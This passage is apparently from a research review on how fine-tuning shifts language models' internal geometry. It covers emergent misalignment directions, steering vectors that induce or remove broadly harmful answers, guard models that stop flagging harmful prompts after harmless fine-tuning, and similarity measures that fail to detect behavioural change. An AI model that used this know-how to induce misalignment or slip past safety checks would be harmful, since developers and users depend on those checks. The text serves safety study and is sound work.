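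Despite its name, this penalty doesn't directly prevent the top-k subspace from rotating, because it doesn't apply to blocks B and C, which turn that subspace to first order. In the earlier matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal, the off-diagonal change that turned the top direction by 10.9 degrees would incur no penalty at k = 1. Increasing the 3 to 3.4 would incur a penalty even though it doesn't turn any direction. With k = 768, the penalty discourages smaller subspaces, such as the top 10, from turning towards other directions within the top 768. This probably explains why the measured rotation still decreased for subspaces of up to 512 dimensions.

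The researchers trained three Llama and Qwen models on mathematics and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks and six others covering science, instruction following, general knowledge, safety and truthfulness. The table gives average scores for two of the models at different values of k. Penalising all directions is the same as penalising any movement away from the original weights.

| Setting | Llama-3.1-8B, maths | Llama-3.1-8B, other | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Qwen2.5-7B, other |
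|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 17.6 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 55.3 |
| Ordinary SFT | 25.7 | 41.6 | 37.8 | 51.1 |
| Penalty, k = 256 | 26.0 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 52.9 |
| Penalty, k = 768 | 26.0 | 45.2 | 39.2 | 53.2 |
| Penalty, k = 2,048 | 24.0 | 43.0 | 38.4 | 54.6 |
| Penalty on all directions | 18.2 | 41.1 | 37.1 | 55.2 |

The default setting improved on ordinary SFT in every column, but the scores on the other benchmarks come from one answer per question. With four answers per question, Llama's gain on those benchmarks fell from 3.6 points to 0.1, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 2.0 to 0.8. After a further stage of RL, the advantage was more consistent, ranging from 1.1 to 1.4 points across the three models. Training used 6% more GPU time and 63% more peak allocated memory than ordinary SFT.

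The penalty on all directions is the closest thing to a control, but with the same λ it constrains far more of the matrix and almost stops Llama from learning mathematics. A weaker overall penalty, tuned to give the same mathematics score, would be a fairer comparison. A penalty on a random block of the same size would show whether the top directions in particular matter. They may well matter, because the top block contains about 5% of the entries but about 20% of the gradient energy in the first attention layer.

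### From general abilities to safety

The safety results only weakly support a link with rotation. In the Qwen2.5-7B experiment, the safety score fell from 74.5 to 70.1 after SFT on mathematics and rose to 72.9 after RL. With four answers per question, the scores were 73.0, 70.3 and 71.9. This resembles the decline and recovery in the card game, but the restoration tests used only the card game, so they don't show whether restoring the original singular vectors would also restore safety.

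Reducing rotation didn't reliably protect safety either. With four answers per question, the penalty raised the safety score over ordinary SFT by 2.7 points in Llama, 0.9 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.2 in Qwen2.5-7B. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, protected safety best in Qwen2.5-3B. It kept the score at 66.0, compared with 65.9 before training and 60.8 with the penalty, although it moved the model's average activations further than the penalty did.

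RL doesn't always restore safety. When Jin and colleagues applied it to Qwen-2.5-7B without SFT first, the safety score fell from 74.5 to 6.5 in 400 steps. Accuracy on a set of difficult science questions also fell, from 33.9% to 15.2%. The angles in this run are worth measuring because RL rotated the top subspaces only slightly in the public checkpoints that Zhu and colleagues examined. If the angles are small here too, that would show that safety can collapse with hardly any rotation.

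Abro and Tahir report that their filter restored safety lost during harmless fine-tuning, on three separate measures and without any safety data. Editing a weight update can therefore repair safety, but their filter removes the update's weaker components instead of restoring the original singular vectors. To test rotation directly, researchers could apply each of the three equal-sized restorations described above to a model whose refusals weakened during fine-tuning, then measure its refusal of harmful requests and its general ability.

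## Shared directions in emergently misaligned models

Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. If all these datasets moved a model in the same direction, a developer could check that one direction after every fine-tune. Models that start from the same checkpoint and are fine-tuned on similar-looking advice seem to share a direction. The agreement is much weaker when the datasets differ in format, and vectors that point in very different directions can have similar effects on behaviour.

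### A direction that transfers between models

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice. A judge model scored the fine-tuned model's answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and 18.8% of answers met both conditions.

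At each of the 48 layers, the misalignment direction r is the average activation on misaligned answers minus the average on aligned ones. This is the same method used for the refusal direction described earlier.

Adding r to the original chat model at any single layer from 12 to 31 made it misaligned. In the middle layers, up to 50% of its answers were misaligned.

To test the effect of removing r, they took it from a smaller medical fine-tune with nine rank-1 adapters. Removing r from that model's activations cut misaligned answers from 11.25% to 1%. Removing the same r from a model fine-tuned on reckless advice about extreme sports, with 336 larger adapters, cut them from 20.2% to 4.5%. Nadaf, who reviews these results, adds that removal eliminated 90% of the misalignment in another model, and that the directions from different fine-tunes had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four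 layers.

The successful transfer is good evidence that these models rely on something in common. The cosines are weaker evidence about what training changed, because r compares two groups of answers within one model, and the original model might separate the same answers along a similar direction. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compares activations before and after training. It reports moderate-to-high overlap between a fine-tune's effects on its training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts, but this overlap is within a single fine-tune, not between fine-tunes on different datasets.

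Soligo and colleagues also trained a version of the model with a single rank-1 adapter, which can only add multiples of one vector to the residual stream. The vector learned in training had a cosine of 0.04 with r at the same layer, an angle of about 88 degrees. In a 5,120-dimensional stream, cosines between random vectors have a standard deviation of 0.014, so 0.04 is about 2.9 standard deviations above zero. The two vectors are probably related, but only weakly.

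Removing r from the activations at that layer still cut misaligned answers from 17% to 4%, while removing it from the adapter's vector cut them only to 13%. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from removing activity along r that the adapter didn't add. The effects of r and the adapter's vector become more alike in later layers, where the activation changes reached a cosine of 0.42 when Soligo and colleagues added each vector to the chat model.

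### Six vectors in Llama-3.1-8B

Hunter reached the opposite conclusion in a draft posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025. The draft compares steering vectors from six misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding a steering vector to a model's activations changes the model's behaviour. A research group had trained three of the six models, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. A fourth was an independent replication of the medical model. Hunter trained the other two, one on helpful answers full of profanity and one on malicious data.

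The vectors formed three pairs. The two medical vectors had a cosine of 0.853, finance and sports 0.746, and profanity and malice 0.412. Cosines between vectors from different pairs were near zero or negative, such as −0.235 for medical advice and profanity. The average medical vector was 100.2 degrees from the average of the profanity and malice vectors, and projecting one pair onto the other gave a length of 0.236, or 5.6% shared variance. Hunter concludes that these are independent mechanisms.

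Calling the directions "independent" isn't quite right, even on these numbers. Two random vectors in a 4,096-dimensional space almost always make an angle between 87 and 93 degrees. An angle of 100.2 degrees is about 11 standard deviations from perpendicular, so the pairs point in somewhat opposed directions. The shared variance is also about a hundred times the 0.05% expected for a random vector and a two-dimensional subspace. Hunter treats angles below 45 degrees as evidence of shared structure, but in a space this large, even a much wider angle can be very unlikely to occur by chance.

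The steering experiments are harder to reconcile with independence. Hunter's profanity and malicious vectors were 57% to 64% effective on the other group's advice models, while the advice vectors were only 12% to 15% effective on Hunter's models. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so no angle between the vectors could have predicted this difference. Some of it may be due to the models being steered, which had different rates of misalignment before steering and may each respond differently to the same vector.

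Another weakness of the draft is that it uses one training run per condition. The similarity between the two medical models is some evidence that the results are repeatable, but it doesn't show how much the other vectors would vary between runs. The draft's introduction also describes a dominant shared component that its results contradict.

### Different vectors with the same effect

A simple model shows how steering can work across a large angle. Let g be the direction in which a small change to the activations most increases harmful behaviour. Adding a small vector v then changes the behaviour in proportion to the dot product of g and v, whatever v does in other directions. If two unit vectors both have a cosine of a with g, their cosine with each other is

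cos(v₁, v₂) = a² + (1 − a²)c,

where c is the cosine between the parts of v₁ and v₂ that are perpendicular to g.

With a = 0.2 and unrelated remainders, the cosine is 0.04, the value Soligo and colleagues found. With a = 0.5 and c = −0.57, the vectors are 100 degrees apart, as in Hunter's comparison. In both cases the vectors have equal effects on the behaviour. The actual results may have arisen differently, but a near-perpendicular angle doesn't rule out a shared effect.

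Steering experiments showed the same pattern for a different behaviour, whether a model's written reasoning states what influenced its answer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) built vectors for three models, some by averaging activations and others by optimisation. The absolute cosine similarity between the two kinds was at most 0.04, yet they changed behaviour comparably.

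Successful steering is therefore weak evidence about whether a direction has rotated. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Adding an honesty vector from the original model to the misaligned one lowered that rate and raised its honesty score above the original's. The paper concludes that misalignment "does not rotate the honesty direction". But the vector could have had these effects even if it were far from the fine-tuned model's honesty direction. Extracting the honesty vector again after fine-tuning and measuring its angle to the original would test for rotation directly.

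### Why the comparisons disagree

Data format accounts for a good part of the disagreement. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted misalignment directions from models trained on advice, on code, or on the same content rewritten in the other format. For example, they turned medical questions and answers into programs that returned the same bad advice. They also used a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

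| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
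| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The two aesthetic datasets express the same preferences, but changing the format lowered the cosine with the medical direction from 0.80 to −0.12. Even the two medical datasets reached only 0.46. A high cosine between two models trained on advice may therefore be partly due to both having learned from questions and answers in ordinary prose.

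Noise could also lower these numbers. Training in code format produced about half as much misalignment on average, which would leave fewer misaligned answers for estimating a direction. If two independent estimates of the same direction have a cosine of 0.25 with each other, and the other direction is known exactly, a true cosine of 0.8 between the directions will be measured as 0.4. Splitting each model's answers in half and comparing the resulting directions would show whether the estimates are this noisy. Noise alone wouldn't explain cosines that stay negative across all the layers, though.

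An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence against a universal misalignment direction. The result does rule out using the insecure-code direction as a general remedy. But it's unclear whether the increase comes from something specific to insecure code or from disturbing the model, because there was no comparison with removing a random direction.

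Within one format and one base model, the agreement extends to which parts of the network are involved. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B on medical, financial and sports advice. For each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each head's output moved the original model towards the misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three versions, whereas random rankings would almost never have even one top-five head in common.

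Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Replacing random heads from the same layers gave 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%. The test used only nine prompts, but the financial and sports effects are large. The shared ranking is less convincing, because they estimated all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, written by the medical model, which would make the directions more alike.

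There is less reason to expect a shared direction when each model has learned a different narrow behaviour. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on advice that was appropriate in its own setting, such as choosing farm animals by sex. The models then applied the same habit to questions about people, and misaligned answers on gender equality rose from at most 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1%. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, the rate never exceeded 2%. Each model misbehaved mainly in areas related to its training data, so the models had no broad misalignment to share.

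How far misalignment spreads also depends on the task. In a synthetic dataset with six tasks, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread further between subject areas on tasks that the aligned model had already learned well.

Data format can't explain all of Hunter's result, because the Llama medical vectors were separate from the finance and sports vectors even though all of them came from advice. The base model or the layer may also matter. Hunter took each vector from the layer where it steered best, and these layers varied slightly. A concept's direction can change within a few layers, so vectors taken from different layers can look less alike than they would at the same layer. Applying the same extraction method to the Llama and Qwen models at every layer would distinguish between these two explanations.

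The treatment of common components can distort the result as well. One of Hunter's tests removes the average direction of a group of vectors and compares what is left. Suppose that n unit vectors all have the same cosine with each other. After the average is removed, every pair has a cosine of

−1 / (n − 1),

however similar the vectors were to begin with. Three nearly identical vectors would end up at −0.5, and six at −0.2. Negative cosines after such a step are therefore not evidence of separate mechanisms. If a common component needs removing, it should come from other models, such as harmless fine-tunes of the same base.

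### A reckless-speaker subspace in the untouched model

All the directions so far come from models that were already misaligned. Nadaf looked for one in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning, and chose it before training the models used to test it. The contrast between reckless and cautious speakers, described earlier, gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of medicine, finance, sports and code, pooled over 24 layers.

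All six pairs of subjects overlapped by similar amounts, from 0.479 to 0.545, with a mean of 0.513 compared with 0.00078 by chance. The code subspace also shared these directions, with 89% of it falling inside an eight-dimensional core built from all four subjects.

Writing style gave the higher overlap, 0.801, and typical angles between subjects of about 25 degrees, compared with 45 degrees for the reckless speaker. Nadaf argues that this comparison is unfair, because formal and casual writing differ in much the same way whatever the subject. A more useful test is whether the reckless-speaker core lies inside the style core. Their overlap was 0.182, so Nadaf puts 82% of the reckless-speaker core outside style. The reckless-speaker core's overlap with a topic core was 0.097.

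The average understates the similarity in some directions. An overlap of 0.182 between eight-dimensional subspaces means that the squared cosines add up to 1.46. Nadaf reports that only the first one or two are sizeable, so the two cores come close to sharing one or two directions. The overlap does not show whether those directions are among the ones that change behaviour. The descriptions of the speaker all used the same sentence frame, which may account for some of the overlap between subjects.

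The subspaces show how the model responds to descriptions of a speaker before fine-tuning. To test whether fine-tuning moves different models the same way, Nadaf compared the activation shifts in three published models trained on medical, financial and sports advice. Their similarity was 0.90, with a range of 0.84 to 0.94 across layers. Random adapters of matching size gave an empirical null of 0.11, well above the chance level of 0.014. Removing a common component did not change the result for the real models.

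Random adapters are a better control than random vectors, but they are untrained, while the three real models share a starting checkpoint, training recipe and advice format. Comparing models trained on good medical, financial and sports advice would show how much of the 0.90 comes from those similarities. All three datasets also belong to the family in which Li and colleagues found high cosines, so the result doesn't extend to insecure code.

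### Removing and adding the subspace

Nadaf intervened on a version of the subspace with up to four dimensions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. During fine-tuning on risky financial advice, Nadaf projected the subspace out of every activation at those layers, so the model could not use those directions in its later layers or receive training signals through them. Nadaf stopped removing the subspace before testing the finished model. Other experiments removed the subspace only while a finished model was answering, added the subspace's first direction to the untouched model, or filtered the weight gradient. The table gives the share of misaligned answers over 83 groups of prompts.

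| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal, 27.5% with a random subspace |
| Removed from activations only while answering | 17.7% | 27.9% with no removal, 28.2% with a random subspace |
| Added to the untouched model | 45.4% | 0.0% with a random vector |
| Removed from the weight gradient | 26.6% | 26.7% with no filter |
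| Weight gradient limited to the subspace | 11.5% | 26.7% with no filter |

Removing the subspace during training eliminated misaligned answers in every group of prompts. It also did so in a model trained on extreme-sports advice, which gave misaligned answers 25.9% of the time without the removal. The subspace has a fairly high cosine, 0.565, with a direction associated with the model's normal assistant behaviour. Nadaf therefore repeated the experiment after excluding that direction, and the rate was again 0.0%.

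But with the removal, the fine-tuned model gave no bad financial advice either, compared with 90.2% of answers to financial questions without it. Nadaf had set a limit of five percentage points for this loss. The intervention therefore didn't separate broad misalignment from the narrow behaviour, and it may have stopped the model from learning to play a bad adviser at all. A harmless fine-tune kept its trained behaviour under the same removal, but Nadaf points out that this was measured by the alignment score, which a harmless model would pass anyway.

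Switching the removal off before testing also makes the result harder to interpret. The model was trained with part of each activation missing and tested with that part restored, so it might have learned to give bad advice only under the training conditions. Testing it with the removal still in place would show whether it had. The random subspace doesn't control for this possibility, because it would contain only about 0.08% of an activation's squared length, while the reckless-speaker subspace contains much more. Nadaf acknowledges this difference but didn't run a control that removed a similar share. The style subspaces, already extracted from the same model, would be a natural choice.

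Removing Nadaf's subspace after training eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Soligo and colleagues got much larger reductions by removing a single direction, but they extracted it from a misaligned model and could remove it at every layer instead of three. Nadaf's subspace may matter more while misalignment is forming than afterwards, or the smaller reduction may just be due to a weaker intervention.

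For the opposite test, Nadaf added the subspace's first direction to the untouched model:

h′ = h + αsu,

where h is an activation at one of the three layers, u is the direction, s is the typical length of an activation at that layer and α sets the dose. At doses of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, the share of misaligned answers was 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. At least 98% of answers were still coherent. At a dose of 0.50, fewer than 5% were, so the overall rate of misaligned answers fell even though most of the coherent ones were misaligned.

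This is strong evidence that the direction can cause broad misalignment, since a random vector of the same length had no effect at these strengths. It's weaker evidence that fine-tuning causes misalignment through the same direction, because an instruction to act recklessly might also produce harmful answers without involving whatever fine-tuning on a particular dataset changes.

### Why blocking the weights had no effect

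Filtering the weight gradient left misalignment almost unchanged. In these runs, Nadaf trained only the attention and MLP matrices that write to the residual stream, and removed the part of each gradient that would make them write along the subspace. A trained matrix could still write in another direction, and the frozen parts of later layers could turn that signal into activity along the subspace. Filtering the gradient therefore blocks only direct writing, whereas removing the subspace from activations also removes activity that arises indirectly, at the chosen layers.

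The run with the opposite filter fits this explanation. When the trained matrices could write only along the subspace, 11.5% of answers were still misaligned, and the model gave bad financial advice 50.7% of the time, compared with 80.1% without a filter. Writing directly along the subspace can therefore produce some misalignment, but training can also produce misalignment without it.

Nadaf also tried three edits to weights after training. One removed a direction for a harmful disposition from the untouched model, after excluding directions the model uses to portray villains. This reduced the model's ability to write villains' dialogue and similar text more than it reduced its preference for misaligned answers. Another edit subtracted the reckless-speaker component from the weight updates of the three published models. It didn't selectively reduce broad misalignment in any of them, perhaps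 because the component held only about 0.3% of the update's energy. A random subspace, also with 12 dimensions, would be expected to hold 0.23%.

The remaining edit stopped six matrices in the untouched model from writing along the subspace. Adding the direction to the activations still caused misalignment, starting at the same dose as before, 0.15. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace the edit was supposed to have cleared.

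These failures show that this subspace of activations is a poor guide to which weights to edit, but they don't rule out that another edit could work. Two of the three edits changed a model that wasn't already misaligned. Adding the direction to the activations also bypasses the six edited matrices, so that test mainly shows that later layers still respond to the direction. The results for all three edits come from the probabilities the model assigns to prepared answers, not from judging answers it wrote.

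Nadaf found a more relevant weight subspace by combining the updates of the three published models. In a new fine-tune, 17.1% of the energy in the output-side LoRA factors lay in this eight-dimensional subspace, about a hundred times the 0.16% expected by chance. Blocking the subspace during training cut the share to 0.08%, but misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The model's ability to produce villains' dialogue and similar text declined much more. Models can therefore share a subspace far more than chance predicts even when the behaviour largely doesn't depend on it.

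### What the first training step predicts

Nadaf also asked whether the first step of fine-tuning already points towards misalignment. The experiment used insecure code and an educational version of the same code, and measured a margin for each test prompt: the log-probability of a prepared misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. Adam's first step moves every weight by nearly the same amount, in a direction given by the sign of its gradient. The predicted change in the margin for prompt i is

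∇Mᵢ · u, with u = −sign(∇L),

where L is the loss on the training data and both gradients come from the untouched model.

Across 75 groups of prompts, this prediction had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual change in the margin, both early in training and after 375 steps. It forecasts well which prompts will change most, but it is much less useful for identifying dangerous data. The predictions for insecure and educational code had a correlation of 0.99, and insecure code pushed the margin only about 7% further than educational code did. A first step on ordinary harmless conversations pushed it further than insecure code did.

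The judged answers didn't separate the two datasets as expected either. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. Nadaf describes the forecast as fine-tuning "reading" the reckless-speaker subspace, but the calculation uses gradients over all the trained weights and never measures that subspace. The forecast supports the idea that the model's initial state shapes where training has an effect, but doesn't show that this particular subspace is responsible.

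A related experiment held the amount of bad data fixed at about 230,000 tokens and spread it over four subjects. Training on all four together raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than adding the four separately trained updates did. Nadaf interprets this as evidence that bad examples from different subjects reinforce a common idea of who is speaking.

However, this result depends on the choice of measure. The log-probability of aligned answers rose too, and on the full margin the difference changed sign, to −9.2. A harmless mixture also raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 115.2 nats, compared with 128.2 for the bad one. But the models wrote misaligned answers 26.9% of the time after the bad mixture and only 1.0% after the harmless one. The four-subject rate wasn't reliably higher than the average of 15.4% for one subject at a time, though.

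### The effect of the training method

Nadaf's results all come from one model at one scale, trained with LoRA, but the training method can change the direction in which a model's activations move, even when the data is the same. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. Low-rank LoRA produced 3.4% misaligned answers and moved the model's activations towards a misalignment direction, with a cosine of 0.17 at rank 1. Updating all the weights produced 0.3% misaligned answers and moved the activations slightly away from that direction, with a cosine of −0.10.

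They also found some support for a shared direction. Adding one model's direction to another model that shared only its pretraining produced 2.83% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction reduced the rate from 21% to 10%. These effects are smaller than Nadaf's, but they come from a different model size and partly from full fine-tuning.

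Interfering with the direction during training can also increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt continually pushed a model away from it while training the model on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50% in three runs with different seeds. Pushing along random vectors of the same length didn't raise the rate. Nadaf's method sets the activation along the subspace to zero, whereas a constant push makes it negative, so the model may learn to compensate during training. If that compensation remains when the push stops, the model ends up more misaligned than before.

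Nadaf's subspace also comes from a model that had already been through alignment training. Repeating the extraction on the base model would show whether the reckless-speaker subspace existed after pretraining or whether alignment training created it.

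## Which measurements predict a change in behaviour

A developer checking a new version of a model needs measurements that predict untested behaviour. Most geometric findings so far describe models whose behaviour the researchers already knew. Fewer studies test whether the measurements predict behaviour, usually by scoring the similarity of many models and checking whether the scores correlate with differences in the models' behaviour.

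### Do similarity scores track behaviour?

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) argues that a good similarity measure should react to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. The paper tests CKA, orthogonal Procrustes distance and PWCCA, a form of canonical correlation that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations. Most of its language experiments used BERT, a small model from 2018.

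Procrustes distance is the squared difference between two sets of activations after the best rotation:

d(X, Y) = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗.

If X and Y both have norm 1, this equals 2 minus twice the normalised Bures similarity, so strong directions dominate it less than they dominate CKA.

To test the sensitivity of three measures, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first. For each measure, they stopped when the damaged activations were further from the originals than those of a network trained from another random seed. Before any deletion, a linear classifier could identify the sentiment of 80% of sentences, compared with 50% for guessing. PWCCA reached the stopping point with about 55% of the components deleted, when the classifier's accuracy was still 75%. Procrustes distance reached it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%, and CKA only at 97%,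 with accuracy at 63%.

PWCCA has the opposite weakness. The PWCCA distance between the seventh layers of two networks with different random seeds was larger than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network, so the seed affected the measurement more than depth did.

A more formal test used the most accurate network in a set as the reference and measured every other network's distance from it. The test then calculated the rank correlation between these distances and the gaps in accuracy.

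| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

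The high correlations come from drastic changes, such as moving to another layer or deleting most of the activations. The third row is closest to a comparison of model versions, because all 100 networks started from the same pretrained BERT. The activations came from ordinary sentence pairs, yet they carried some information about failures on unusual ones. But a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in ranks, and accuracy in this set ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. An auditor would also have to run the behavioural test before choosing the most accurate model as the reference.

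Procrustes distance predicted behaviour only slightly better than CKA and PWCCA, averaging 0.58 over the language tests against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. Its advantage is that it never did much worse than the best measure.

### Later benchmarks

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to 24 measures and six tests on language, image and graph networks. No measure did well everywhere. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

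Even for language models, how well CKA predicted differences in behaviour depended on how behaviour was measured. Among ten BERT models that differed only in their random seed, pairs that were less similar by CKA tended to differ more in their output probabilities (a correlation of 0.48) but not in their accuracy (−0.06). Output probabilities are the finer test, because two models can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. The best predictor of accuracy differences was a simple statistic, the difference in how evenly two models' activations were spread out, with a correlation of 0.35. All these correlations are rough because they come from only ten models.

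The eigenspace overlap score, the closest of the 24 measures to subspace overlap, did worse than chance on the same BERT models. Its correlations were −0.38 with accuracy differences and −0.21 with output differences. The score averages the squared cosines of the principal angles between two models' activation subspaces, in a space with one dimension per prompt. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and the sentiment test has 872 sentences. Two 768-dimensional subspaces of an 872-dimensional space must share at least 664 dimensions, so the score can hardly fall below 0.86.

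In a test more relevant to auditing, Klabunde and colleagues planted artificial clues to the correct label in the training data and varied the clues' reliability between groups of models. A measure did well if it gave higher similarity scores to models from the same group than to models from different groups. CKA separated the groups perfectly in the image and graph examples, scoring 1.00, but scored only 0.38 in the BERT example, where no measure exceeded 0.64. Detecting that a language model has learned to rely on a hidden clue therefore seems hard, even when researchers know what to look for.

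Newer work hasn't changed this picture much. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) proposes new measures, tests them on both benchmarks and reports that their performance depends heavily on the task. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) found that measures with stricter alignment constraints separated model families better. Separating families is useful for tracing a model's origin, but judging a measure by it assumes that models from one family should look alike.

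Comparisons of current language models give mixed results. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports a consistent relationship between CKA and how models behave when they interact. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares all 91 pairs of 14 models, describes models with similar representations but different reasoning. Versions of a single model are usually much more alike than models from different developers, so a measure that tracks behaviour across developers may be too coarse to detect a change between versions.

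### Guard models after harmless fine-tuning

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) studied three guard models, which screen messages for another model and flag harmful ones. They fine-tuned the guard models with LoRA on 2,000 harmless instructions and compared their activations on harmful and harmless prompts before and after fine-tuning.

Class separation in the table is the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, divided by the sum of the two groups' spreads. Movement is the average distance that activations moved within a safety subspace extracted from the original model.

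| | Granite Guardian | LlamaGuard-3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 85% → 0% | 5% → 15% | 35% → 5% |
| CKA with the original | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Class separation | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 1.01 |
| Distance between averages | 12.19 → 0.00 | 12.34 → 9.97 | 11.03 → 7.94 |
| Movement | 48.6 | 46.0 | 17.2 |

The table doesn't support Hossain and colleagues' conclusion that CKA and class separation predict safety more reliably than movement does. LlamaGuard and WildGuard have the same CKA, but their refusals moved in opposite directions. Class separation rose slightly in WildGuard, even though it lost most of its refusals. The distance between WildGuard's group averages fell by 28%, but the spread within each group fell by about 31%, so the activations shrank as a whole.

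Three models would in any case be too few to show that a geometric measure predicts a change in behaviour. Each measure has a one in six chance of ranking three models in the same order as their change in behaviour, and the study calculates six measures, so at least one could easily match by chance.

The refusal rates are also imprecise because they come from a keyword search of the answers to 20 harmful prompts, so each answer counts for five percentage points. LlamaGuard's refusals rose from one to three. Guard models normally return a label instead of a refusal, and the keyword search couldn't classify 90% of LlamaGuard's answers even before fine-tuning. A larger test on four benchmarks confirms that WildGuard became less safe, with attack success rising from 9.2% to 17.1%.

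Granite Guardian's exact zeros look more like a numerical failure than a geometric finding. The cosine between its old and new activations was also 0.00. If the saved activations were all zeros, they would produce every zero in the table, and a numerical failure in the model might well also explain why its output was unclassifiable for all 20 prompts. Scrambled activations wouldn't explain a CKA of zero, because with only 64 prompts the standard formula gives unrelated high-dimensional vectors a score close to 1. Checking the saved activations for zeros or invalid numbers would show whether the failure was numerical.

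Hossain and colleagues also trained a version of each model with a penalty on movement in the safety subspace. Setting aside the suspicious run leaves five. Across these, the rank correlation between the share of class separation retained and the change in refusals is −0.6. This is the opposite direction from their claim, but five runs are too few to establish a negative relationship.

### Harmful requests that a model still recognises

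WildGuard's results would make sense if fine-tuning left the model able to recognise harmful requests but changed how it responded to them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in chat models. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, models that had refused nearly all harmful requests answered as many as 85.7% of them.

Guo and colleagues applied the model's output matrix to the residual stream at each layer to see which tokens scored highest. Scores for words that begin a refusal still rose through the middle and late layers, but scores for words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and higher. Adding a fixed refusal-style opening to the answer cut the rate of harmful answers by 50% without changing any weights, which means the model still had much of what it needed to refuse.

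They also replaced the activation at the first generated token in one version of the model with the activation from the other version. The results suggested that the choice between refusal and compliance changes mainly at the final layer. However, a replacement there is almost certain to work, because only the final normalisation and the output matrix come after it. The same replacement had little effect a few layers earlier, which is more informative.

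A measure of class separation could miss this kind of failure, since harmful and harmless requests may remain as distinct as before. It would be more useful to measure how activations align with the directions that produce a refusal at the output.

### Weight updates in safety-sensitive directions

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, weight an update by its expected effect on safe answers. For each weight matrix, they flatten the update into a list of numbers, compress it with a random projection to a vector w of 4,096 numbers and calculate

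overlap score = wᵀFw.

F is the Fisher matrix, estimated from gradients on 100 safe answers and compressed the same way. A high score means the update moves weights in directions that strongly affect those answers.

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model and a Llama model on seven datasets. A score based on the original model's Fisher matrix generally separated harmful data and bad advice from harmless data when they updated all the weights, but not when they used LoRA. They suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which would make the original model's Fisher matrix less relevant.

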